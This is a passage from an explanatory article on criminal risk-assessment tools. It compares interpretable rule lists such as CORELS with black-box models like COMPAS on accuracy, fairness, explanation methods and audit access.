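Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data.

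The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and reading it is enough to see which attributes it uses directly, so no testing is needed. It does not use race, but it does use sex directly, since it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record and not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

Rudin also argues that tools with more inputs are more exposed to data-entry mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 answers with a 1 percent chance of error, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. With three answers, about 3 percent will. This comparison overstates the danger for COMPAS risk scores if, as equivant says, most COMPAS questions measure needs and do not affect those scores. Still, a person can check three facts more easily than a long questionnaire.

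She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task. A county could then compare those results with a vendor's claims before buying a tool. Companies have little reason to volunteer this comparison, since it's hard to charge for a short list of rules.

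### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

Wang, Rudin and colleagues tested Rudin's claim on 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years. For each task, they compared how often the best interpretable model and the best black box gave the higher score to the person who reoffended, in pairs where only one did. Over two years, the gap was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Broward and 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky, where the black box ranked fewer than one extra pair in 100 correctly.

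One of their Broward models gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and having any charge in the past three years. The predicted chance of a new conviction is 12 percent with no points, 27 percent with one, 50 percent with two and 73 percent with three. In Kentucky, the simple points tables ranked people less accurately than the other interpretable models did, and on one task slightly less accurately than the PSA.

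*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that the gaps in accuracy between interpretable and complicated models are small because whether someone commits a crime months or years from now is partly random, which leaves little extra pattern for a complicated model to find. But this may not hold for every dataset. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) found trade-offs among accuracy, fairness and interpretability in parole records from Georgia, and no model was consistently best. A county can measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on its own data before deciding whether to use one.

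Moving a model to a different location affected its accuracy more than its complexity did. When Wang and colleagues trained ordinary machine learning models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, ranking accuracy for general reoffending over two years fell by 3.5 to 6 points. Interpretable models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky lost between 4.6 and 12 points. A published formula from another state may therefore predict poorly even if it is easy to read.

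### Readable rules with unequal results

Reading a rule does not reveal its error rates, as the age rule in the COMPAS dispute showed. The same is true of CORELS lists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced CORELS, reports that the lists produce almost the same disparities between Black and white defendants as COMPAS does.

A developer can add a fairness requirement to the search. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) did this with COMPAS data. An unrestricted list was right 68.1 percent of the time and had a gap of 0.217 on a measure of unequal error rates. A list designed to equalize those rates reduced the gap to 0.048, but its accuracy fell to 59.1 percent. That is a large loss, since predicting that nobody in ProPublica's data will reoffend would be right about 53 percent of the time and have no gap. A third list, designed to make predictions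 equally reliable for both groups, was right 64.5 percent of the time. The developer still has to choose which kind of equality to pursue, as in the COMPAS dispute.

Reducing a disparity doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the existing tool is poor. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system that had been in use for more than 15 years. They built interpretable models that predicted better, had smaller gaps in error rates and always lowered a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

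They also looked at how several equally accurate models may disagree about the same prisoner, a problem that readability does not remove. The models disagreed less in practice than they could in theory, and the researchers found that giving each prisoner the lowest risk assigned by any of these models worked well. An agency that did this would need to publish all the models, since a person who saw only one could not check the result.

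### What post-hoc explanations are good for

Some agencies will keep using black boxes, and explanations can help their developers find mistakes. Rudin herself describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments suggest that she was too optimistic about finding signals that nobody is looking for. But an engineer reading a list of named inputs has an easier job, and would notice if a risk score depended on a case number.

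The explanation software needs testing too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that, while its comparison of methods was being built, reading the wrong part of LIME's output reversed every explanation. The test for this error is now to run LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and check that the input's coefficient is positive. An agency could do the same with a toy risk tool that adds points for race, to check that its software reports those points.

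Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. They cite a study of radiologists who used an AI to find lung lesions. Heat maps made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and more likely to accept the AI's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. The radiologists could check the highlighted part of the lung themselves, but a judge can't check what a defendant will do. This difference may be why explanations have helped less in the loan and biography experiments. Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can help people predict how a model will respond to a changed input.

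That ability helps someone contesting a decision. Kentucky's 2011 table added 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, and 14 points made a person high risk. Suppose a defendant with 14 points learns that 7 of them came from the pending case, and his lawyer finds that a court had already dismissed it. The corrected score is 7, which is moderate. If the tool were a black box, the lawyer could use a SHAP report or a counterfactual to find the same entry, then confirm its effect by rerunning the tool with the corrected record.

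### Giving auditors data and access

Vendors often resist audits to protect their formulas. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. For each classifier, they knew the gap between two groups' average predictions. A second program, acting as the auditor, then tried to estimate that gap.

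Increasing the number of queries, from as few as 4 to as many as 100, reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the auditor's program was large enough to learn from the extra answers. Enlarging that program reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3. Goyal, Cen and Ho explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

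The classifiers had only five inputs, and real tools may be harder to audit, but sampling arithmetic supports the conclusion. If a tool rates 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another high risk, an auditor who samples 50 people from each can estimate the 30-point gap only to within about 19 points. With 1,000 from each group, the margin is about 4 points. However, an uncooperative operator can mislead an auditor who can only query the tool.

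An auditor cannot measure error rates or calibration through queries alone, even unlimited ones, because the tool's output does not include what people did later. The auditor needs case records with each person's score, race, release decision, time in jail and later outcomes, under rules that protect privacy. Different agencies often hold these records, so a court or legislature may have to order them to cooperate. The auditor also needs the dates of any changes to the tool or the recommendations, since mixing cases from before and after Kentucky's 2011 law would confuse the effects of the score with those of the new policy.

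Northpointe's trade secrecy did not prevent Wisconsin from studying COMPAS error rates by race before the *Loomis* ruling, because such a study would not have needed the formula. The state's corrections staff had the scores, and its courts had records of what happened after people were scored.
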